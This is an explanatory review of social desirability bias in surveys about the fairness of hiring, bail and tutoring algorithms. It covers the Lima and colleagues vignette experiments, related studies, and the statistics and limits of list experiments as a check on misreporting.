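# Social desirability bias in surveys about AI fairness, and how behavioural measures could test it

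## What is social desirability bias, and why might it affect surveys about AI fairness?

Social desirability bias is the tendency of survey respondents to shift their answers away from what they think and towards what they believe other people approve of. Survey researchers have worried about it since the 1950s, on subjects such as drug use, voting and prejudice. It also matters for newer surveys in which researchers describe an algorithm that treats one group worse than another and ask the public how fair it is. These researchers hope to inform the design and regulation of algorithms, so they need to know whether the answers reflect what people believe.

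*Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025), by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, reports one such survey experiment. Respondents read about a company that uses an algorithm to score job applicants and decide whom to interview. An investigation then finds that Black applicants get lower scores than similarly qualified White applicants. Respondents rate statements such as "The scores determined by the algorithm are fair" on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

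If she picks −3, she may find the algorithm that unfair. Or she may privately think it flawed but tolerable, worth a −1, but feel that a decent person would judge racial discrimination more harshly. The average ratings in the study were well below zero, and Lima and colleagues list social desirability among its limitations because participants may have reported more negative opinions than they held in order to look better. They suggest that future studies examine people's behaviour rather than their self-reports.

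### How a vignette experiment works

A vignette is a short description of an invented situation. In a vignette experiment, researchers write several versions, called framing conditions, randomly assign each respondent to one, and ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in every other respect, so researchers can attribute a difference in average answers, called the treatment effect, to the text.

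The researchers recruited 716 US residents for the hiring study through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Some participants first read two paragraphs on how American companies have turned away Black applicants and favoured White ones, up to the present day. The others went straight to the vignette. The researchers also told participants either nothing further about the algorithm, that it learns from past human decisions, or that it learns from those decisions and can repeat their biases. Combining these variations gave six framing conditions.

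Vignettes can reduce social desirability bias. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the bias, gives the example of an equity analyst who leaves two small children in Germany with the other parent to work in Singapore for three months. Some respondents read that the analyst is the mother, and others that the analyst is the father. Researchers compare the two groups' answers to see whether they blame mothers more, so no respondent has to say so openly.

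This protection depends on hiding the sensitive comparison from respondents, but the hiring vignette tells all of them that Black applicants score lower than similar White ones. The contrast between framing conditions does stay hidden, since a respondent who reads about historical discrimination has no way of knowing that others did not. The rating, however, is about as exposed to social desirability bias as an answer to a direct question on racism.

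Surveys can ask about fairness less pointedly by not naming particular groups. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) presented 1,193 people with algorithms for hiring or bail decisions and referred only to "marginalized" and "privileged" groups, mainly to see which groups came to mind. When participants were later asked which groups they considered historically marginalised, 81.6% mentioned racial minorities, so leaving race out of the text probably did not stop people from thinking about it.

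### The view, the answer and the norm

Bursztyn and colleagues define the bias with three quantities. The latent attitude, y\*, is the view the respondent holds. The answer, y, is what she reports. The norm, N, is her estimate of how a typical member of her reference group thinks one ought to answer. She finds it uncomfortable both to depart from N and to misreport her view, so she balances the two discomforts. If her latent attitude is −1 and she takes the norm to be −3, she might answer −2, and the bias is then y − y\* = −1. Another respondent who perceives the same norm but whose latent attitude is −3 reports −3 with no bias. The distortion in a survey average therefore depends on both how many respondents disagree with the norm and how strongly they feel its pressure.

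N also varies from person to person. A respondent whose friends think that complaints about racist software are overblown may give a higher rating than she believes is right. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, make the same point about racist views, which people hide in some circles and flaunt in others. They prefer the term "sensitivity bias" because it also covers distortions that have little to do with approval, such as those caused by fear of a fine or of violence. On their account, the bias arises only if the respondent has an audience in mind (possibly herself), believes that this audience can at least roughly infer her answer, has an idea of which answer it prefers, and expects to suffer in some way for giving a different one. If any of these conditions is missing, answers to a direct question should not show the bias.

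Most people can easily guess the preferred answer in the hiring case. When someone fills in a web form alone, it is less obvious who would judge them, or what they could lose by giving any other answer.

### Why shade an anonymous answer?

Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish three motives: material costs, social image and self-image.

Fear of material consequences such as prosecution leads people to deny tax evasion or benefit fraud. Nobody can be prosecuted for an opinion about an invented company's software, so this fear should have little effect on answers about it, though it may still have some. Lima and colleagues admitted only Prolific workers with an approval rate above 95%, and some workers might worry that an offensive answer could lower their rate. Online anonymity is also imperfect. The *Atlas* cites evidence that worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a similar platform, could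 lead to personal information, and that postcode, gender and date of birth are together enough to identify 87% of the US population.

Respondents worry about their social image when someone might think badly of them. A web survey removes the interviewer and leaves only the researchers whom respondents imagine reading the data. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a Norwegian experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to a telephone or web interview after the 2019 local elections and checked whether they had voted. Overreporting of turnout was 4.2% by telephone and 2.8% on the web, so removing the interviewer reduced it by a third.

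Anonymity does not remove concern for self-image, because respondents still see their own answers. Ticking −1 for a racially biased hiring tool may conflict with a respondent's view of herself as someone who opposes racism, even if her answer is confidential. Promises of confidentiality may even do harm, since heavy emphasis on anonymity can signal that a question is sensitive. In an anonymous online survey about AI fairness, self-image is therefore the motive to worry about most, followed by a weakened concern for social image.

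In 1984, the psychologist Delroy Paulhus drew a related distinction between impression management and self-deception. The two differ in how aware people are of what they are doing, according to the Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding*. This work led to a 40-item questionnaire, and UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)* gives an example item for each component. Someone who denies "Once in a while I laugh at a dirty joke" is probably managing an impression, while someone who agrees with "I am a completely rational person" may well believe it.

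Self-deception makes survey answers hard to correct. If a respondent sincerely believes that she strongly opposes biased algorithms but actually holds a milder opinion, she is hiding it from herself rather than from the researchers, so more privacy will not reveal it.

### What looks like the bias but is not

Several other processes can move a rating on the same scale, and a single answer does not show which of them was at work.

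A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and go along with it. A respondent who has just read two paragraphs on racial discrimination in hiring might conclude that the study is meant to produce harsh ratings, and so give one. Social desirability bias comes instead from following a social norm, which would apply even if the researchers had no hypothesis. The two effects often push ratings in the same direction, but not always. If the respondent had suspected that the researchers wanted to show how much people trust algorithms, the demand effect would have raised her rating while the norm lowered it. Lima and colleagues rightly treat the two as separate limitations.

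Acquiescence, or yea-saying, is a tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. All eight fairness and trust statements in the hiring study favour the algorithm, so acquiescence pushes ratings towards 3 while social desirability pushes them towards −3, and the two can partly cancel. Both biases push towards agreement with four other statements in the survey, because agreeing is the easy answer and also the socially approved one. One is "The algorithm should not be determining scores for screening job applicants", and the other three affirm that racial discrimination in hiring exists.

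Random errors, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong button, can go in either direction, so they should roughly average out in a large sample. Sudman and Bradburn (1974), in *Response Effects in Surveys*, note that psychologists who build tests ordinarily assume errors with a mean of zero. This assumption fails at the end of a scale, where someone who means −3 can only slip upwards. Researchers can tell random error from bias when they have records to compare with the answers. In a study of Ugandan businesses that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, 85% of the firms that evaded tax denied it. Across the undesirable behaviours in their review, false denials far outnumber false confessions, which random error would not produce. Researchers cannot make the same comparison for hiring algorithms, because there are no records of what people privately think about them.

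Social desirability bias is hardest to distinguish from a sincere change of mind. Suppose a respondent who would have answered −1 reads about decades of discrimination, comes to see the algorithm as part of a larger wrong, and answers −2. Her answer isn't biased, because her latent attitude has changed, and the experiment was built to detect that change. Another respondent could go from −1 to −2 after reading the same passage only because it reminded her what she is supposed to say, and the data would look the same in both cases.

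### From personality trait to survey situation

Psychologists first encountered the problem in personality tests. In 1957 Allen Edwards published a scale of 39 items from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a large clinical questionnaire. Judges had agreed unanimously on whether each item was desirable or undesirable. Later writers credit Edwards with the idea that some people are more prone than others to give flattering answers about themselves, although he used "social desirability" chiefly to describe a property of test items.

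Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, saw a flaw in Edwards's scale. A student who denies having fitful sleep might be trying to look good, or she might sleep well. They instead chose items about behaviour that the culture approves of but hardly anyone manages, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone". Their final scale had 33 items. The desirable answer was "true" for 18 of them and "false" for 15, so that agreeing with every item would not produce a high score. When 31 students took the test twice, a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.89, as expected of a stable trait, which Crowne and Marlowe interpreted as a need for approval. Crowne (1983), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that high scorers were also more conforming, cautious and persuadable outside the test.

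The survey researchers Sudman and Bradburn treated self-presentation as one of many influences on answers. They collected the methodological studies they could find and coded their results, treating each study as a survey respondent. They examined how answers varied with the wording and position of a question, the interview method, the interviewer and the respondent. A person asked about income, for example, may leave out gambling money from embarrassment, but may also just forget a dividend. More than three decades later, Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, concluded that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and "largely situational". It depends on the survey's design and on whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report, and it happens when people edit their answers before giving them. According to slides from the National Academies, this editing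 is deliberate but sometimes automatic.

The difference between these accounts matters for vignette experiments. If the bias were purely a trait, random assignment would spread approval-seekers about evenly across the framing conditions. If the situation also matters, the vignette's wording is part of that situation, and two versions may lead the same kind of person to edit their answers to different degrees. Both accounts have supporting evidence and are compatible, but the situational one raises more concerns for the design of framing experiments.

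### Why AI fairness is a special case

All of this assumes that respondents have an attitude to misreport. Blair and colleagues say that their model requires each person to have a single true value, and that it fails when people hold no specific attitude but answer anyway. This assumption is safe for tax evasion but doubtful for AI fairness, because the hiring vignette combines a sensitive subject, race, with an unfamiliar one, AI. In the hiring study, 80.72% of participants had no training or work experience in AI. People can have opinions without training, but the earlier research that Lima and colleagues review suggests that laypeople often badly misunderstand how algorithms work. Some think a machine cannot be prejudiced and must therefore be fairer than a person, while others see algorithms as exploitative.

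A respondent with no settled view has to form one on the spot, and she draws on what she knows about race. She knows it is wrong for a manager to mark down Black applicants, and she applies the same judgment to the software. She is taking her attitude from the norm rather than using the norm to hide an attitude she already had. Her −3 is hardly a misreport, but it would be rash to assume that it reflects a firm opinion about algorithms or predicts how she would treat one.

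How often this happens probably varies by question. Many people can answer from conviction whether it is fair to score Black applicants lower than equally qualified White ones, no matter who or what does the scoring. To respond to "I would strongly rely on the algorithm to calculate scores", they need a view on a tool that most of them have never thought about using. Participants nonetheless answered the different sets of questions similarly, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.88 between the three kinds of fairness and trust. They could have applied one real conviction throughout, or they could equally have had only a general sense of something bad and let it shape their answers to all eight statements.

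For some algorithms, the direction of any bias is unclear. The second experiment by Lima and colleagues included affirmative algorithms, which give priority to members of historically marginalised groups, and opinion on these divided along political and racial lines. Liberal respondents may feel that they ought to approve of such a system, while conservative respondents may feel that they ought to object. On Blair and colleagues' account, there is no reason to expect sensitivity bias from respondents who cannot tell which answer their audience would prefer.

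## What have surveys found when they describe algorithmic discrimination in different ways?

When people read that an algorithm discriminates, they rate it on average as unfair. Changing the background information they receive, such as the history behind the discrimination or the group it harms, has had smaller and less consistent effects. In the most detailed study, a passage on historical discrimination seems to have moved White respondents and other respondents in opposite directions. All these findings rely on self-reports, so social desirability bias could affect any of them.

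### A biased hiring algorithm, with and without its history

Critics of research on algorithmic fairness often argue that it studies software in isolation and overlooks the surrounding injustice. They expect people to judge algorithms more critically after considering that context. Lima and colleagues tested this expectation with their vignette about a racially biased hiring algorithm.

Participants rated two statements about each of three kinds of fairness, and two more about trust. Distributive fairness concerns the outcome, here the scores. Procedural fairness concerns how the algorithm calculates them, and interpersonal fairness concerns respect for the applicants and their dignity. On a scale from −3 to 3, the averages for trust and the three kinds of fairness were all between −1.41 and −1.28. Participants also tended to agree that the algorithm should not be scoring applicants (1.34)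 and that its scoring process needed to change (1.95).

Some participants, though, rated a racially biased algorithm as fair, despite any pressure they felt to call it unfair. The distributive ratings had a mean of −1.41 and a standard deviation of 1.51, slightly larger than it could be if nobody had answered above zero.

On average, the historical passage made no detectable difference. Among participants who received no explanation of how the algorithm learns, it changed the distributive rating by −0.01 points (standard error 0.20), so the data are compatible with a true effect of up to about 0.4 points in either direction. The explanations did not detectably change average fairness or trust either, although participants had evidently taken them in. Those who read that the algorithm learns from past human decisions agreed 0.60 points more strongly that algorithms repeat human biases, and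 the increase was 0.76 points for those who also read that it can perpetuate those biases. Lima and colleagues suggest that the basic vignette may already have implied what the explanations said, since it described an algorithm that reproduced a familiar injustice.

The picture changed when the researchers allowed the effect of the passage to differ by race. Their model was:

rating = a + b × passage + c × White + d × (passage × White)

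Here "passage" is 1 for participants who read about historical discrimination and 0 for the rest, and "White" is 1 for White participants and 0 for the rest. The effect of the passage is then b for non-White participants and b + d for White participants. The coefficient d, called the interaction, is the difference between these effects. For distributive fairness, b was 0.388 and d was −0.657, so the passage raised ratings by about 0.39 among non-White participants and lowered them by about 0.27 among White participants.

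| Outcome | Average rating, all participants | Effect of passage, non-White participants | Effect of passage, White participants | Difference between the effects (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive fairness | −1.41 | +0.39* | −0.27 | −0.66* |
| Procedural fairness | −1.28 | +0.38* | −0.35* | −0.73* |
| Interpersonal fairness | −1.33 | +0.31* | −0.23 | −0.54* |
| Trust | −1.40 | +0.19 | −0.28 | −0.47* |

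*Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

These shifts are modest, at roughly a quarter of a standard deviation or less, and neither group came close to approving of the algorithm. The average distributive rating among White participants was −1.32 without the passage and −1.59 with it, while among non-White participants it was −1.56 without the passage and −1.17 with it. Lima and colleagues describe the non-White participants as becoming more positive, but "less negative" would be more accurate.

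The evidence that the two groups responded differently is stronger than the evidence that either group's ratings changed. White participants' ratings fell significantly only for procedural fairness. The researchers also ran ordinal regressions, which use the order of the answers without assuming equal steps between them. In these regressions, the difference between the groups remained significant for all three kinds of fairness but not for trust, and the rise among non-White participants was no longer significant on any measure.

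Opinions about what should happen to the algorithm followed the same pattern. After reading the passage, White participants agreed about 0.31 points more strongly that it should not be scoring applicants, while the others agreed 0.35 points less strongly. These differences disappeared once the researchers accounted for fairness and trust ratings. That fits their view that people first judge the algorithm and then decide what to do about it, but it would also fit the explanation that a general impression influenced every answer.

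### Who counts as disadvantaged?

Lima and colleagues call White participants "Advantaged" and everyone else "Disadvantaged". They recruited the two groups separately to get similar numbers, and got 372 White participants and 344 others. Of those 344, 127 identified as Black, 123 as Asian and 39 as mixed. The remaining 55 chose another category or withheld their race.

Only about 37% of the "Disadvantaged" group were Black, although the passage and the vignette concern discrimination against Black applicants. Asian and White respondents both read about an injustice to other people, but only White respondents are told that their own group benefits. Lima and colleagues say they pooled the groups partly for statistical power and partly because of research on the advantages White Americans have over several minorities.

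They also analysed the groups separately. The passage raised distributive ratings by about 0.31 points among Black participants, 0.30 among Asian participants and 0.36 among the rest, so pooling the groups does not seem to have created the pattern. But the estimates for the smaller groups are very uncertain, and only three of the twelve comparisons with White participants were significant at the 5% level. This study alone is not enough to conclude that Black Americans become more tolerant of an algorithm that discriminates against them when they read about the history of such discrimination.

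### Why might the groups have moved apart?

The researchers had expected White participants' views to stay the same or become more favourable, because earlier research suggests that people often defend arrangements that benefit them. Their views instead became less favourable, and the researchers offer several explanations.

The passage is more likely to have reminded White participants of racial injustice than to have taught them about it, because it did not strengthen their belief that such injustice exists. Their agreement was already high, at 1.91 out of a possible 3. Participants from minorities may have needed no reminder. This could explain why White participants became harsher, but not why the others became milder.

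Lima and colleagues suggest that the ratings were milder because participants compared the algorithm with people. The passage describes decades of discrimination by human employers, and even a biased algorithm may look better by comparison. Participants did tend to think humans were more biased than the algorithm. Those who received no explanation of how the algorithm learns averaged 5.3 on a scale where 4 meant equally biased and 7 meant that humans were definitely more biased. Earlier studies also support the idea. In one, emphasising that doctors can be biased increased support for medical algorithms, and in another, women were more favourable to hiring algorithms when the alternative was evaluation by men.

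The authors connect both ideas to a theory of moral judgment by the psychologists Kurt Gray and Samuel Pratt, who argue that people judge wrongs by comparing them with a template in which an agent harms a vulnerable victim. The passage may have drawn White participants' attention to the victims and other participants' attention to the human agents. Or it may have evoked different folk theories of algorithms, with some people picturing a rational assistant and others an instrument of exploitation. The study did not measure these folk theories, so this explanation is conjecture. Beliefs about racial injustice differed between the groups and were correlated with fairness ratings, but the passage did not change those beliefs, so they cannot explain its effect.

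None of the four explanations involves misreporting, but the authors considered it as an explanation for answers to another question. White participants who had read the passage described themselves as more liberal than White participants who had not, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Reading two paragraphs should hardly change someone's politics, so the participants who read them may have been trying to make a better impression.

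To check, Lima and colleagues invited everyone back a month later for a short survey that did not mention racial injustice, and 569 people took part. Most gave the same political answer as before. Among the White participants who had read the passage, 28 gave a different answer, and on average they had reported being more conservative in the original study than they did a month later. If they had been trying to make themselves look better, they would have reported being more liberal in the original study. The researchers therefore think that random assignment probably put more liberals in one group by chance.

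The check is useful but narrow, because it relies on 28 people and concerns political labels, not fairness ratings. If, by chance, the White participants who read the passage were already more liberal, they might have rated the algorithm more harshly even without reading it. The authors doubt that this matters much, since political leaning explained almost none of the difference between racial groups in their analysis.

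### Changing the algorithm instead of the background

For their paper on affirmative algorithms, Lima and colleagues ran two experiments, one on hiring with 598 participants and one on bail with 595, and varied what the algorithm does in each. In the bail vignette, an algorithm estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend within two years and recommends whom to release before trial.

All participants read that the algorithm had learned from past human decisions. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four conditions, three of which described how the algorithm treats people with similar qualifications or criminal records. An affirmative algorithm favours members of historically marginalised groups, a discriminatory one favours members of historically privileged groups, and a fair one treats all groups equally. The control condition did not describe how the algorithm treats groups.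 The vignettes avoided the loaded words "affirmative" and "discriminatory". Participants rated the algorithm's fairness from 0 to 6 and answered questions on trust, objectivity and support.

These descriptions had large effects. In a model that included the experimental conditions, the type of algorithm accounted for 19% of the variation in fairness ratings not explained by the other conditions in hiring, and 24% in bail. The table shows how average fairness ratings differed from the control condition.

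| Description of the algorithm | Hiring | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| Treats all groups equally | +0.67 | +1.14 |
| Favours marginalised groups | −0.55 | −0.85 |
| Favours privileged groups | −1.44 | −1.09 |

All six differences are statistically significant. In hiring, participants rated the affirmative algorithm 0.90 points fairer than the discriminatory one. In bail, the gap was only 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may accept some priority for marginalised groups when candidates compete for a job, but see less reason for it when each defendant is judged separately.

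Social desirability could have widened the gap in ratings between the equal-treatment and discriminatory algorithms, since almost everyone knows which they should prefer, but it is unlikely to have created the whole gap of more than two points. It also does not easily explain the ratings for affirmative algorithms, because people disagree about which answer is socially approved.

In hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported affirmative algorithms more and judged discriminatory ones more harshly, but ratings of the equal-treatment algorithm did not vary with politics. In bail, the researchers found no significant difference by politics in how participants responded to the four types of algorithm, but they did find one by race. Non-White participants rated the affirmative bail algorithm 0.79 points fairer than White participants did, and their trust and support were both 0.94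 points higher. The researchers found no such racial difference in hiring. They point out that Americans discuss injustice in criminal justice largely in terms of race, whereas debates about hiring also involve gender and sexual orientation.

Beliefs about who is marginalised may explain part of this, because someone who thinks no group is marginalised has little reason to see an affirmative algorithm as anything but favouritism. When asked which groups came to mind, liberals named racial minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people more often. In the bail experiment, White participants named racial minorities less often than others did.

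### The historical passage again

Both experiments also varied what participants did before the vignette. Some read two paragraphs on historical discrimination and then rated how fair hiring or bail decisions are in their country. The paragraphs closely resembled those in the earlier hiring study but did not mention race. Others gave the same ratings without reading the paragraphs, and a third group went straight to the vignette. These differences had no significant effect on ratings of any type of algorithm in either experiment.

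The passage did somewhat affect answers to the question that came straight after it. Participants who read about injustice in bail rated the country's bail decisions about half a point less fair on each of four measures. In hiring, only ratings of procedural fairness fell, by 0.29 points. Perhaps people accepted the passage about the courts but did not think it relevant to the software. They may also have given the answer that seemed expected after the passage, then returned to their own views when the subject changed.

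The hiring experiment also did not fully randomise who read the passage. Lima and colleagues first recruited only the two groups that did not read it. When they found no difference between those groups, they suspected that asking about fairness was too weak a prompt, and a week later they recruited new participants to read the passage, as they disclose in a footnote. People who read the passage could therefore differ from those who did not because of who happened to be on Prolific that week. The comparison of algorithm types does not have this problem, because the researchers assigned those at random within each group. In the bail experiment, they recruited all participants at the same time and again found that the passage had no effect on ratings of algorithms.

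This null result does not contradict the racial split in the earlier study, where the passage also had no effect on average. Testing for the same split would require comparing how White and non-White participants responded to the passage. The analyses in the paper on affirmative algorithms instead compare how they responded to the *types of algorithm*, so the split has not yet been replicated.

### What the researchers say about biased answers

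Lima and colleagues name three threats to the results of their study of the biased hiring algorithm. The first is a floor effect. Everyone was largely negative about the algorithm, so the passage may have had little room to lower ratings further, which could explain the small effects. The average rating of −1.4 was above the minimum of −3, but participants who had already chosen −3 could not go lower. Lima and colleagues propose more neutral vignettes that do not openly call the algorithm discriminatory, or examples of its output that let readers judge for themselves.

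They also acknowledge a possible demand effect, because both the passage and the vignette were clearly critical of racial discrimination. They reply that a strong demand effect should have appeared in all participants, not only White ones. This argument depends on different groups responding to the same cue in the same way.

They worry about social desirability because participants may have wanted to be "perceived more favorably in the context of the study". They do not estimate how large this bias might be or offer evidence against it. To address it, they suggest behavioural measures and more implicit manipulations.

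The limitations section of the paper on affirmative algorithms discusses social desirability but not demand or floor effects. Lima and colleagues are more specific there about where the bias might arise. They think it could have made answers more negative particularly when the algorithm was discriminatory, or when participants were in a condition that brought up the fairness of hiring or bail. They note that those conditions did not affect participants' judgments, which is some evidence against the second possibility. But people might still exaggerate their dislike of discriminatory algorithms regardless of what they read beforehand. Lima and colleagues again recommend behavioural measures and give one example, people's interactions with algorithms, but neither paper describes an experiment that would use such measures to test for the bias.

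### Other surveys that face the same problem

Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, varied who was discriminated against. They asked 604 Americans, 442 of them White, to think of a friend of another race but similar to them in age, gender, education and economic status. Participants then read nine scenarios in which they and the friend used the same automated system and one of them got a worse result. For instance, a banking website offered one of them a loan at a higher interest rate. Participants were randomly assigned to one of two groups. In one group, the participant got the worse result in every scenario, and in the other, the friend did.

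Participants of colour rated the outcomes 0.49 points less fair, on a seven-point scale, when they themselves lost out than when their friend did. They also trusted the systems less and reported more negative emotion. White participants' fairness ratings hardly differed between the two conditions (0.05 points, far from significant), although the abstract describes an opposite pattern among them. The contrast is clearer on other questions, where White participants trusted the systems 0.28 points more when they themselves lost out and were 0.68 points less inclined to call the outcome questionable or problematic.

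Self-presentation could contribute to this. White respondents may feel that they look principled when they object to a friend of colour getting a worse loan, but petty when they object on their own behalf. Their answers could also be sincere. White participants thought it considerably less likely, by 0.82 points, that such things would happen to them in everyday life. If they saw their own bad result as a fluke and their friend's as part of a pattern, they had good reason to question their friend's more. The ratings fit both explanations. Kim and colleagues discuss their unrepresentative sample, focus on friends and broad racial categories as limitations, but not whether the answers were honest.

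Their scenarios also differ from the hiring vignette in that participants read only that one person did worse and had to infer that race was the reason. In one scenario, an automated program rates two equally good job interviews and only one candidate gets an offer. Participants considered this outcome among the fairest of the nine, and also the most likely to happen in their own lives. In the hiring vignette, an investigation has already established racial bias, so some of the disapproval in that study may depend on respondents being told this.

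A survey of parents shows how people respond to bias that is not explicitly racial. In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) asked 4,378 American parents how a school district should decide which pupils get a tutor. They used a nationally representative panel, unlike the studies that recruited through Prolific. Each parent compared a predictive algorithm with one randomly chosen alternative. A majority considered the algorithm fairer in every comparison, from 54% against school counsellors' judgment to 81% against a lottery.

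The parents then read that, after a year, the district had noticed that the algorithm wrongly rated pupils who often changed schools as having little need, because it had no records from their previous schools. Many of these pupils came from poorer families, and the algorithm never recommended a tutor for them. Before reading this, 63% of parents had called the algorithm the fairer method. Afterwards, 43% said the district should use it.

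The difference between those figures does not isolate the effect of the update, because every parent read it, leaving no comparison group, and the question had changed from which method was fairer to which one the district should use. Johnson and Zhang say that clearly marking the update and asking a question immediately afterwards probably pushed all groups towards more negative answers. They believe that comparisons between groups are still valid, and propose that future studies reveal the bias more subtly.

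Comparisons between groups of parents suggest that self-interest plays a part. Among parents who had first preferred the algorithm, those with a high-school education or less were about 10 percentage points more likely to turn against it than those with a college degree. Those with incomes below $30,000 were about 8 points more likely to do so than those with incomes above $100,000. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly. That is surprising if parents were mainly trying to express approved views about inequality, because one would expect liberals to feel more pressure to do so.

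More than two in five parents were willing to recommend an algorithm that they had just learned was failing poorer children. They may have thought the alternatives were worse, although they had read nothing about the alternatives' flaws. Still, the norm against endorsing a biased algorithm was evidently too weak to stop them from recommending this one. Perhaps the norm is weaker for income than for race, or weaker when the bias comes from missing records than when an investigation finds that Black applicants score lower. Johnson and Zhang leave open whether these opinions would carry over into real decisions, and suggest comparing them with the positions people take at school board meetings.

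## How much do people misreport their views on race and discrimination?

Researchers using methods that hide individual answers have found little sign that people understate racial prejudice on average, but larger distortions in what workers say about diversity policies. None of these studies covered algorithms. Their main technique, the list experiment, has also performed poorly in the two known cases where researchers could check its results against the truth.

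### How a list experiment works

Respondents in a list experiment say how many statements on a list apply to them, without saying which. Stanford Magazine's *List Experiment* (2012) describes one about affirmative action. Interviewers read roughly 150 people a list of three things (the federal gasoline tax, the high salaries of professional athletes and corporations polluting the environment) and asked how many of them were upsetting. A second group heard the same list with a fourth item, black leaders asking for affirmative action. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives an estimate of the share of people the fourth item upset.

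The same method could work for AI fairness. Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 people into two equal groups and ask the first group how many of these statements they agree with:

- Banks should close all their branches.
- Websites should make it easy to cancel a subscription.
- The government should spend more on public transport.
- The government should cut the tax on gasoline.

The second group sees the same four statements and a fifth: "It is acceptable for a company to use a hiring algorithm that gives Black applicants lower scores than similarly qualified White applicants." If the first group agrees with 2.05 statements on average and the second with 2.30, the difference of 0.25 implies that 25% of people agree with the fifth statement. Suppose that only 15% of another 2,000 people agree when researchers ask them directly. The estimated bias is 15 − 25 = −10 percentage points,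 meaning people underreport their tolerance of the algorithm.

Of the first four statements, hardly anyone will agree with the one about banks and nearly everyone will agree with the one about subscriptions. Few people will therefore have a total of zero or five, either of which would reveal their view of the algorithm. The statements on transport and gasoline should appeal to different people, which keeps the totals from varying too much.

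Blair, Coppock and Moor explain in their *Supplementary Materials* the two assumptions the method needs besides random assignment. The first, "no design effects", is that the sensitive statement does not change how people respond to the others. It would fail if some respondents gave too low a total because they were so keen to distance themselves from the algorithm. The second, "no liars", is that people count the sensitive statement truthfully. It would fail for someone who agrees with all five statements but says "four" to avoid exposing herself, or for someone who cannot admit her view even to herself.

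In online surveys about AI fairness, people probably distort their answers mainly to protect their self-image. A list experiment hides each answer from the researchers, but respondents still know which items they counted. It could therefore find no bias even if many people were giving answers that made them feel better about themselves.

A list experiment also measures only whether people agree with a statement, not how strongly. In the hiring study by Lima and colleagues, a respondent who privately rated the biased algorithm at −1 might have answered −3. Both ratings mean disagreement with "The scores determined by the algorithm are fair", so a list experiment would not detect the two-point difference.

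### The cost in precision

Hiding answers makes estimates much noisier. Blair and colleagues give this formula for the variance of a list estimate when the two groups are equal in size:

variance = [p(1 − p) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1)

Here p is the true share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, and N is the total number of respondents. V is the variance of the count for the other statements, and C is the covariance between that count and agreement with the sensitive statement. In past list experiments, V averaged 0.75 and C averaged 0.025. With p = 0.5 and N = 2,000, the list estimate has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for a direct question with a bias of 10 points. The variance of the list estimate is about 14 times as large, so researchers would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

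Most of the noise comes from the term 4V. People differ in how many ordinary statements they agree with, and these differences obscure the effect of the sensitive statement, which only half the sample sees. In the hiring algorithm example, the estimated bias of −10 points would have a 95% confidence interval of about −18 to −2. With the 716 participants of the real hiring study, a list estimate would have a margin of error of roughly ±13 points.

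Direct questions give more precise estimates than list experiments, so they can be closer to the truth even when they are slightly biased. According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which corrects several figures in the original article, a list experiment with 1,000 people is the better choice only if the direct question's bias exceeds 5.6 points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points. For researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias with 1,000 people, it would have to exceed 16 points.

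Many list experiments have been too small. Blair and colleagues examined 264 and judged that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth in 98 of them. Only 59 were large enough to both improve on a direct question and reliably detect bias. Researchers can roughly halve the variance by giving everyone two lists with different ordinary statements and adding the sensitive statement to one of them.

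### Thirty years of list experiments on prejudice

Surveys in the decades before 1997 suggested that White Southerners had come to resemble other White Americans in their racial attitudes. *Racial Attitudes and the "New South"* (Kuklinski, Cobb and Gilens, 1997) used a less obtrusive measure to avoid social desirability bias and found that prejudice in the South was still high. If so, some of the apparent progress came from people becoming less willing to express prejudice to an interviewer.

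Later evidence does not show that people generally hide racial prejudice in surveys. Blair and colleagues tried to find every list experiment conducted up to the end of 2017, published or not, and compared the results with direct questions on the same subjects. The table shows the average difference for several topics. A positive number means that more people agreed with the sensitive statement when asked directly than in the list experiment.

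| Topic | List experiments | Direct minus list (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +3.8 | −2.4 to +9.5 |
| Religious prejudice | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 |
| Prejudice against gay people* | 16 | −1.0 | −8 to +6 |
| Selling one's vote | 19 | −8.4 | −13.3 to −3.7 |
| Voting in an election | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 |
| Support for authoritarian regimes** | 21 | +14.2 | +7 to +21 |

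*Questions on which researchers expected people to underreport prejudice.*
*\*\*Questions on which researchers expected people to overreport support.*

On race, people admitted to slightly more prejudice when asked directly than the lists implied, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers were "frankly quite surprised" by how little bias they found on prejudice of any kind. Using the corrected figures, they estimate that the true bias on another question of this sort would probably be between −5.2 and +12.8 points. Even at the lower end of that range, only about one person in twenty would be hiding a racist view.

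This is reassuring for surveys on AI fairness, but the nine experiments are a narrow and rather odd collection. Four come from a single 1994 survey, two are about a Spanish-speaking family moving in nearby, and one is about whether Barack Obama is a Muslim. Respondents did not judge a case of discrimination in any of them.

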